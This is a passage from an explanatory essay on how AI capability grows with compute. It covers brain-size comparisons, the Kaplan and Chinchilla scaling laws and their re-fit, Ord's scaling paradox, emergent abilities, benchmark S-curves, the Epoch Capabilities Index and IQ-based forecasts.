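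There is also evidence of reorganisation. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. But this share seems to rise with brain size, so the higher human figure could partly be a by-product of having a larger brain. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* warns that researchers have persistently mistaken the large human cortex for a special human feature.

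Comparisons with other animals suggest that brain size alone is a poor measure of hardware. Elephants have larger brains than humans, but *The elephant brain in numbers* estimates that the elephant's cerebral cortex has 5.6 billion neurons, against about 8 billion in chimpanzees and 9 billion in gorillas. Adjusting for body size doesn't solve the problem. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that capuchin monkeys and gorillas rank differently by relative brain size than by ability.

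Comparing people comes closer to holding the brain's design fixed. Yudkowsky reports a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured intelligence, so size accounts for about 9% of the variation in intelligence. Childhood nutrition may affect both, so the true effect of size could be smaller. The mathematician John von Neumann was extraordinarily productive, though his brain was nowhere near twice the average size. Among humans, at least, brain size seems to matter much less than other factors.

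Language and culture further complicate the comparison, because humans can build on what millions of others have discovered, while chimpanzees pass on very little. Much of the gap in achievement could therefore come from the ability to accumulate knowledge, a single step that a still larger brain wouldn't repeat. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes the growth of the brain as several cycles that reinforced one another, some within a lifetime and some across generations. In such a process, brain size doesn't account for a fixed share of the result.

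Yudkowsky replies that accumulation needs individual intelligence too, since chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also doubts that humans have exhausted the gains from sharing knowledge. The printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing, and AI systems that could copy skills exactly might bring more. These are good reasons to expect further jumps, but we can infer little from a jump at a threshold about the returns on either side of it. A small increase in hardware could have an enormous effect at one point, and a further hundredfold increase could then have almost none.

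### Faster minds and more minds

Hardware can also make a mind faster or support more minds. Yudkowsky argues that adding more minds brings the lowest returns, making them larger or faster brings higher returns, and designing them better brings the highest. He thinks speed matters because many discoveries have to come one after another. A neuron fires about 100 times a second at most, so anything a person does in one second takes no more than about 100 steps in sequence. A 2013 processor could complete about 10¹⁴ steps in sequence in a day. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

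A mind that runs twice as fast does twice as much thinking per day, but it may not produce twice as many results, because experiments take time. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, doubling the speed of thought shortens it by only a quarter, and no increase in thinking speed can shorten it by more than half. High-energy physicists already have to wait for particle accelerators. But Yudkowsky notes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their researchers' time is scarcer than their equipment.

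Recent hardware growth has done little to increase this kind of speed, because most of the growth has come from doing more calculations in parallel. This helps run larger minds or more of them, but it speeds up a single chain of thought only where the work within each step can be divided.

Yudkowsky's main example of the returns from adding more brains is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" on the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with advice from several strong young players. The team played far better than any of its members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. His win suggests that adding more brains brings very poor returns.

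The example is weaker than it sounds, because most of the voters played too poorly to add much to the analysis, and Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions. Also, a team that plays far above its best member has gained a good deal from its numbers, even if it loses to Kasparov. Above all, the players could share ideas only by talking and writing. Copies of an AI system could all start with the best player's skill, and they might be able to pass on a finished analysis without explaining it.

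## Training compute and prediction error

Records of chess programs, weather forecasts and brains mix the effect of hardware with that of everything else that improved alongside it. Researchers can isolate the effect of compute better with language models, by training the same kind of model hundreds of times and varying only its size and the amount of text. In these experiments, more compute lowers a model's prediction error very predictably, but each tenfold increase lowers it by less than the last.

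### How a scaling experiment works

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss, L, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 represents the same uncertainty as a choice among e², or about 7.4, equally likely tokens. Researchers call e^L the perplexity.

A scaling experiment has four steps.

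1. The researchers fix a model design and a collection of text.
2. They train many models, varying the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D.
3. They record each model's final loss on text that it hasn't seen before.
4. They fit a formula to the results, and ideally test it by training a much larger model.

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A model's shape hardly affected its loss, even when the ratio of width to depth changed 40-fold. Scale mattered much more. With the best use of each compute budget C, loss was proportional to C^(−0.050), so ten times the compute cut the loss by 11%. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger models, recommending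 a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text for ten times the compute.

Two years later, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) overturned that advice. The team trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three analyses, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes on each. For each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models couldn't represent enough and larger ones used up the budget before they had trained on much text. As budgets grew, the best size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times as large.

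To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, while Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of Kaplan and colleagues' earlier error to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to a model's weights shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

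### The formula and its re-fit

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to all their runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because a writer can continue most sentences in several ways. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is that from limited training text.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants didn't fit the data. They recovered 240 of the runs from a chart by reading each dot's position and colour, then refitted the formula.

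| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.35 | 2,085 | 0.37 | about 20 |

There were two mistakes. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13%, and the fitting program stopped before it found the best fit. The program also produced error margins so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The re-fit agrees with the other two analyses and with the 20 tokens per weight that DeepMind actually used for Chinchilla, but it is still imprecise. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half of B itself.

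Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the model sizes reported in the original paper differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes that the listed designs imply. The fit is nearly the same with either set. Overcounting or undercounting every model's weights by the same number would matter more, since it can move α anywhere between 0.20 and 0.48. Counts differ in this way when one study includes the weights that represent the vocabulary and another leaves them out, which partly explains why Kaplan's results and Hoffmann's differ.

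The ratio of 20 tokens per weight minimises the loss for a given training budget, but not the cost of running the model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many developers train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. These models have a somewhat higher loss than the same training compute could achieve.

### What ten times the compute buys

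The formula has two inputs, model size and the amount of training data. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can increase one only by reducing the other. If the developer chooses the split that minimizes prediction error, the formula can be rewritten with compute as its only input.

1. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so C = 6ND. A model with 1% more weights can therefore read about 1% less text.
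2. At the best split, such a trade no longer changes the loss. That requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
3. Combining the two conditions, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)).
4. Putting these back into the formula, both terms shrink at the same rate:

L = E + K C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α+β)

The exponent κ is 0.155 with the original constants and 0.178 with the re-fit. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss above the floor E by 30% or 34%, respectively. The total loss falls by a much smaller percentage, because most of it is the floor. The table uses the re-fit, for which K is about 2,700.

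| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Change in total from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.324 | 2.141 | |
| 10²³ | 0.215 | 2.032 | −5.1% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.143 | 1.960 | −3.6% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.095 | 1.912 | −2.4% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.063 | 1.880 | −1.7% |

The last rows are extrapolations. Chinchilla used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the largest of the nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew a little more slowly at high budgets than a power law predicts, so the formula isn't exact even within their data. The figures apply only to DeepMind's text and its way of dividing text into tokens.

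### Ord's scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, Toby Ord argued that these laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". On one of Kaplan's charts, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a million-fold. This matches the exponent of 0.050, which implies that halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. By the same reasoning, the data required grows as the 11th power. He adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each step without changing the shape of the curve.

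Ord's arithmetic is correct, but one over the loss is an arbitrary measure of quality. Kaplan and colleagues had already pointed out that adding random tokens, which no model can predict, to the text would raise every model's loss by the same amount. If that amount were 3, the same million-fold increase in compute would remove only a third of the loss instead of half. They suggested that how far the loss is above the noise floor would be a more meaningful measure.

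The loss on real text also has a floor, E. If E is 1.82, no amount of compute can halve a loss that is below 3.64. Ord also observed that the Chinchilla results bend on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and concluded that the scaling is even worse than a power law. He is right about one over the total loss, which can never exceed 1/1.82. But any power law bends on such a chart when a constant is added to it, and subtracting E makes the fitted curve straight again.

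Halving the loss above the floor takes 49 times the compute with the re-fitted constants and about 88 times with the original ones. That is an elasticity of only 0.15 to 0.18, but the increase in compute is far smaller than a million-fold per halving. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. If the formula held for them, each roughly halved its predecessor's loss above the floor.

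This defence has a weakness, because nobody has measured the floor directly. The two fits' estimates of it differ by 0.12, and the entire loss above the floor at 10²⁴ FLOP is only about 0.14, so we have only a rough estimate of the avoidable error at the frontier. The returns in Ord's example also still look poor after the correction. If the floor for Kaplan's text is also about 1.8, a million times the compute reduced the loss above it from 4.2 to 1.2, an elasticity of 0.09.

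The same results can look much larger on other measures. Increasing training compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.048 per token. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens that adds up to 48, so the larger model gives the whole passage a probability e⁴⁸ times as high, or nearly 10²¹ times. This gain is far more than proportional to the increase in compute, but the elasticity depends on the length of the passage, which is arbitrary.

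Ord is still right that, on the two measures researchers use, total loss and loss above the floor, returns to compute are far below linear, and each tenfold increase removes a smaller amount of loss than the one before. His million-fold figure doesn't measure how much capability is lost, though, because a small change in loss can matter a great deal. The re-fitted formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00 and Chinchilla 1.97. That 1.3% difference accompanied a rise from 60% to 68% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm and a slightly different mix of text, which may have contributed. Ord accepts that financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures of quality, perhaps even faster than the resources.

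### Why the curve might be a power law

One explanation treats a language model as a collection of separate skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls these skills quanta and proposes that a model learns the most frequently used ones first. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a short derivation, roughly as follows.

1. Rank the skills by how often text calls for them, and suppose that the kth skill's frequency is proportional to k^(−(1+a)). If a is 0.34, the thousandth skill is about 22 times as rare as the hundredth.
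2. Learning a skill lowers the loss by a fixed amount on the tokens that need it.
3. A model with the first n skills still does badly on tokens that need the others. Adding up the frequencies of all the remaining skills gives a total proportional to n^(−a).
4. If each skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−a).

Returns diminish here because a model learns the commonly needed skills first. It has to learn nearly eight times as many skills to halve its remaining error, and most of the new ones are rarely useful.

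The theory also implies that if a model must see a skill some minimum number of times to learn it, the number of skills it can learn grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the loss from limited data falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). The exponent for data should therefore be smaller than the one for model size. Hoffmann's original constants fit this well, since an α of 0.34 predicts a β of 0.25 and the fitted value was 0.28. With the corrected constants, the predicted β is 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. So at least this simple version of the theory looks wrong or incomplete, although Michaud and colleagues found tentative evidence that skill frequencies in a real language model roughly follow the power law they expected.

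Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer a rival account that has passed a stricter test. They argue that more training text lets a model use words from further back, because links between distant words are weak and only detectable in a large sample. They used two measured properties of a text collection to predict how fast the loss falls with more data, without fitting anything to the learning curves. The predictions closely matched small models they trained on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. But they also cite experiments in which power laws appear even though the data contain none. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive a similar curve from word frequencies in a toy model that looks back only one token, and they still describe explanations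 from first principles as limited. Without an accepted theory, the main reason to expect the curve to continue is that it has held so far.

### Do small budgets catch up?

A rich developer's advantage might eventually shrink if each extra unit of compute matters less. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes this argument using the original Chinchilla constants. It compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. For both, compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold.

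The difference between their losses first widens and then narrows. It peaks after

ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (0.155 × ln 3.6)

years, which is about 3.3. The table applies their formula to later dates.

| Years | Leader's budget | Small developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
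| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Whether this counts as convergence again depends on the measure. The difference between the small developer's avoidable error and the leader's shrinks after the third year, but the ratio between them keeps growing. The leader's avoidable error is half the small developer's after three years, a seventh after ten and a nineteenth after fifteen.

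Gundlach and colleagues defend the difference in loss as the right measure by asking how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. For 95% reliability, the observer needs a number of tokens equal to about 2.65 divided by this difference, which is 13 tokens when the difference peaks and 79 after fifteen years. The models become harder to tell apart, but 79 tokens is still only a short paragraph. A human judge would need much more text than an ideal observer, so the argument is stronger for casual use than for demanding work.

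Convergence may be faster in running a finished model than in training one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the effective size of the model a user can get at a fixed price per token grows ninefold each year, until the user can afford the best model. In their test-score data, the best models in a fixed price range have been catching up with the best overall, but the gap for models of a fixed size seems constant or may even be growing.

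The argument holds only if all the models learn to predict the next token of the same human text. Their prediction error then approaches the same minimum, and the leader runs out of things to learn. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain what happens when models learn from their own synthetic data or reinforcement learning, where a richer developer may be able to teach skills that the human text doesn't contain. They also make an exception for contests. For example, arithmetic affects only a tiny share of tokens, so failing at it barely raises the average loss, but a competitor could seek out problems that need it. Since frontier developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and many compete directly, the conclusion applies better to the text-prediction stage of training than to finished products.

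The model also assumes that everyone gets better algorithms at the same time. A leader that hid its discoveries for a few years would keep a larger advantage.

### The efficiency hidden in the compute term

Scaling laws relate loss to a number of operations, without any reference to the money, time or electricity that the operations take. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, therefore separates "logical compute", the work that an ordinary dense model would need at a single numerical precision, from the physical resources behind it:

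energy used = logical compute / efficiency

Better chips, lower-precision numbers, sparse models and better software all raise efficiency. In Lu's view, these improvements don't change the scaling law, but they reduce the resources needed to lower prediction error.

When physical resources are fixed, how much progress a developer makes depends on how fast efficiency improves. Suppose a developer uses one year's worth of power on a first run, then uses the same amount again in each of the next ten years. With the re-fitted exponent of 0.178, the loss above the floor falls by 35% if efficiency never improves, by 55% if it doubles every two years, and by 65% if it doubles every 16 months, a pace that Lu cites for image-recognition algorithms. Lu's chart uses an exponent of 0.063, close to Kaplan's, which gives smaller reductions in all three cases.

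Lu interprets the scaling laws and reports no new experiment. The claim that scaling "requires" efficiency doublings is too strong, because developers can also buy more chips and electricity. Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute since 2018. Lu's claim becomes true once spending stops growing quickly.

The re-fitted law gives a rough estimate of what that would change. At the recent growth rate of 4.17-fold a year, compute alone cuts the loss above the floor by about 22% a year, halving it every 2.7 years. If budgets grew only as fast as the economy, and compute doubled every two years, this loss would fall by 6% a year, halving every eleven years. Better algorithms would speed up the decline in both cases.

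## From lower error to higher test scores

A lower loss matters to users only if the model gets more answers right. Developers check this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. As training compute grows, a benchmark score often stays near zero at first, then climbs quickly and levels off, even though the loss falls smoothly.

### How a smooth fall becomes an S-curve

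Suppose a question has a ten-token answer that counts as correct only if all ten tokens are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. That is 11% when p is 80%, and 90% when p is 99%. The table is based on the assumption that each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per token.

| Compute | Accuracy per token | Tokens right out of ten, on average | Answers fully right | Change in points |
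|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 6 | 0.6% | |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 11% | +10 |
| 100 | 90% | 9 | 35% | +24 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 9.5 | 60% | +25 |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 9.75 | 78% | +18 |
| 100,000 | 98.75% | 9.9 | 88% | +11 |

Both columns describe the same model. The average number of correct tokens rises by less at every step, while the share of fully correct answers rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

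The loss on a token is −ln p, so with an average loss of L per token the chance of getting n tokens right is e^(−nL). A question with only one right answer has no floor, because a perfect model would predict every token with certainty. If the loss on its tokens falls as KC^(−κ), as in the scaling laws, the score is

exp(−nKC^(−κ))

The score follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and the curve is steepest at a score of 37%. Longer answers move the curve to the right without making it steeper. At 95% accuracy per token, a model gets 60% of ten-token answers right but only 0.6% of hundred-token answers.

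Real errors aren't independent, since one wrong step can make every later step wrong. Questions also vary in difficulty. For both reasons, the score on a whole benchmark usually rises more gradually than the success rate on a single question would.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, small models scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply beyond a certain scale. This worried people concerned with safety, because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

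Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. When they scored the same kind of arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with scale. The two middle columns of the table above show the same pattern.

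Later work supports the claim that metrics cause much of the sharpness, but scores on individual tasks are still hard to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature. In controlled experiments, where only scale varies, accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute. Across models from different developers, the relation is much noisier. Some researchers now forecast in two steps, first from compute to loss and then from loss to score. Others found that models differ in how much they have been trained on test-like tasks, which distorts comparisons between older and newer models.

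A sudden rise in fully correct answers is a real change for the user, whichever metric researchers choose, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that such a rise needn't come from a sudden change inside the model.

### Why a jump on one task isn't super-linear growth

The first tenfold increase in compute in the table multiplies the share of right answers by 18. That is an elasticity of 1.25, so this step is super-linear. But the elasticity is only 0.5 for the next step and 0.06 for the last. A score that starts near zero can multiply quickly at first, but it can't keep doing so as it approaches 100%.

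General ability covers many tasks, which models master at different levels of compute. Suppose there are 100 tasks, that models master each one suddenly, and that the thresholds are spread evenly over five tenfold increases in compute. Each tenfold increase then adds 20 tasks, so the total grows only logarithmically despite the sudden jumps. For the total to grow faster than compute, each tenfold increase in compute would have to raise the number of mastered tasks more than tenfold, so the thresholds would have to get closer and closer together. Similarly, in Michaud and colleagues' theory of separate skills, each skill arrives suddenly but the loss falls smoothly.

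CSET points out that a relatively small improvement might still unlock a capability valuable or risky enough to justify government intervention. A smooth rise in the total score does not show which task models will suddenly improve at next.

### The best score for a given budget

Zhang and colleagues ask what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, the compute used in the initial stage, when a model learns to predict text. They used results for about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and tested another 2,400 themselves. The models date from 2022 to 2026, and most are versions of freely available base models that other developers trained further. This further training, called post-training, teaches a model to follow instructions or solve problems, and it can change scores a lot while adding little compute.

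The researchers therefore didn't fit the average score. For each benchmark they estimated the level that 98% of models with a given amount of compute stay below. They fitted the curve

q = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀ C)))

where y₀ is the score at very low compute and y₀ + H is the ceiling. They avoided the single best score because it may be a fluke. One model built on a base with about a billion weights, whose name includes "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark on which no other version of that base exceeded 36%. Zhang and colleagues don't say why, but training on the test questions is an obvious suspect.

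If y₀ is 0 and the ceiling is 100%, the odds of a right answer on this curve are proportional to a power of compute, as in chess. The score rises by a nearly fixed number of points per tenfold increase in compute in the middle of its range, and flattens near the top.

To test whether the curves hold over time, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and checked it against the next. The table shows the scores they estimate are attainable with 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used.

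| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Curve over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 83% | Rose at first |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 56% | Stable |
| MATH level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% | Stable |
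| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

For the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models scoring below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This error measures the share of models, not points on the test, so it can be small even when scores fall far from the curve. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve missed the 98% target by 2.2 percentage points, while a flat line that ignored compute missed by only 3.6. On a stricter measure, which also accounts for how far scores fall from the curve, the S-curve's error was about a fifth lower than the flat line's.

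Mathematics was different because post-training improved so much. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the earliest and latest models in their data, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% on MATH level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The rise on MMLU-Pro doesn't necessarily contradict the stable curve, since developers have been training small models on more text, and so with more compute. Before post-training, base models score far below the attainable level on mathematics but close to it on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that knowledge depends mainly on the scale of pre-training.

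The study observes only the models that developers chose to build. The researchers acknowledge that a new training method could raise the attainable scores at every level of compute. Their compute figures also exclude any compute used after pre-training.

### A test near its ceiling

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) claims that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only one to two percentage points on MMLU-Pro. He concludes that scale alone won't lead to human-level AI. His essay draws an S-curve through two models, Llama 3 70B at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10²⁵, and the curve levels off near 95%.

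The "one to two points" figure applies to only part of this curve. By Shukla's figures, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 point beyond 10²⁷. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, between the last two levels.

The evidence behind the curve is thin. Two models can't show where a ceiling lies, and Epoch AI's data give no compute estimate for Claude Opus 4.1. Shukla also takes 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula that number belongs to model size. The exponent for compute is 0.155 with their constants. (The figures don't quite fit together either, because Shukla has the curve reach 95% at 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and yet level off near that score.)

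Even if the curve were right, its shape would mostly reflect the limits of the test. When a model scores 90% on a test where 95% is the practical maximum, it can gain at most five more points, however much better it becomes. A rise from 90% to 93% would look small, but it would remove three fifths of the remaining avoidable errors.

CSET's figures for AI-written programs show how much the choice of measure matters. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. CSET projected 80% for a budget of $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion.

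| Computing budget | Programs that pass | Gain in points per tenfold | Fall in failures per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | | |
| $100 million | 75% | 10 | 29% |
| $1 billion | 80% | 5 | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 90% | 3.3 | 21% |

Returns shrink by two thirds when measured in points, though they are almost constant after the first step when measured by the proportional fall in failures. They are still poor, because the later figures imply that halving the failure rate takes a thousand times the budget. But record pass rates had already exceeded these projections when CSET wrote, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

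### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers have to link easy tests to hard ones to track progress for longer than any one test stays useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this with a statistical model that places the ability of AI systems and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. The model can compare two systems that took different tests by using other systems that took both. It makes no assumption about how ability changes with time or training compute, so it doesn't build a trend into the scale.

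The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to nearly 40 benchmarks. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The units have no other meaning, and there is no human score for comparison.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability. A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

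1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, e^a. An index of this kind is therefore logarithmic in odds and has no true zero, like Elo.

In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose by 8.3 points a year (90% interval 6–11) before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year (13–18) from then until December 2025. In a later Epoch AI analysis, with data to September 2026, the rate is 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 for earlier models. The best score in those data is 162.5, for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

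The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.17-fold a year, or 0.62 orders of magnitude. Dividing the yearly gains by 0.62 roughly converts them to gains per tenfold increase in compute.

| Period or type of model | ECI points per year | ECI points per tenfold training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8.3 | 13 |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 | 25 |
| Models without reasoning, from 2023 | 6 | 10 |
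| Reasoning models, from September 2024 | 14 | 23 |

So the index has grown roughly linearly while compute has grown exponentially, which fits Altman's claim that intelligence is the logarithm of resources. But the conversion attributes all of the gains to training compute, including those from better algorithms and data, reinforcement learning, and the compute that models use when answering. It also assumes that compute grew at a constant rate. Across individual models, the index is only loosely related to compute.

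| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4 by more than 13 points with a fifth of the compute, and GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with an eighth of the compute. Scores rose by about 49 points per tenfold increase in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but by only 16 from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction.

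Comparing different sizes of the same model family is a better way to isolate the effect of compute. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the model with 70 billion weights took about ten times as much compute as the one with 7 billion. The larger model scores 113.6 and the smaller one 98.4, a difference of 15 points. For Llama 3.1, going from 8 billion to 405 billion weights took about 50 times the compute and raised the score from 115.4 to 129.0, which is 8 points per tenfold increase in compute.

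If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 8 to 15 points, recent growth in compute would add 5 to 9 points a year. Frontier models have gained about 14 points a year, so the growth in compute would account for between a third and two thirds of their progress. This estimate is rough because the smaller models' scores are uncertain by several points and Meta increased only the size of its models. A developer who also used more text would probably gain more from the same compute.

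The 2024 speed-up doesn't look like a sudden improvement in the returns to training compute either. Epoch AI found that three of four measures had accelerated, and that separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fitted those three best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. They arrived only in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI trend. However, that estimate may be too early if there was a jump, because the break analysis requires the lines before and after the break to meet.

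The three measures that accelerated focus on mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. The fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate, though it had just one year of earlier data, which may have been too little to detect a change. Still, the general rate of progress may have changed less than the index suggests.

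### Compute and IQ

Because ECI points mean little to most people, some forecasters prefer IQ. According to an informal estimate from 2026, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 50 IQ points, with a range of 25 to 100. Effective compute, which includes better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year by the same estimate.

1. Some IQ tests use the same logistic formula as above. On a typical question, the chance of a right answer rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points.
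2. AI systems typically go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark while effective compute grows about tenfold.
3. If the two S-curves describe the same thing, a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth 50 IQ points.

At that rate, chips that double in speed every two years would add only about 7 points a year by themselves.

The obvious objection is that test designers choose the shape of the curve. Nobody publishes a benchmark that current models have already mastered, scores must level off on any test with a maximum, and designers mix easy and hard questions so that a benchmark lasts longer. The curves could therefore look much the same whether AI was improving quickly or slowly. They are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic compute axis and lopsided on a linear one, which is a good reason to use a logarithmic axis but doesn't justify the figure of 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in compute.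 If a designer doubled the range of difficulty, going from 10% to 90% might take a hundredfold increase, and the same reasoning would give 25 IQ points per tenfold increase.

The second step also compares unlike things, because it uses the width of a whole benchmark, while the first uses the width of a single question. Direct measurements fall below the whole estimated range. On IQ-style questions kept offline, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training, the best systems gained about 15 to 20 points a year between early 2024 and mid-2026. Effective compute grew tenfold a year, so they gained about 15 to 20 points per tenfold increase. This could be an underestimate, because AI systems are much better at some kinds of question than others, which may slow the rise of their overall score.

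IQ also loses its usual meaning at very high scores, because it ranks people against one another and there is little reliable data above about 145. A forecast of an AI with an IQ of 300 therefore extends the formula far beyond the score of anyone who could have taken the test.

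## Compute spent on reasoning and reinforcement learning

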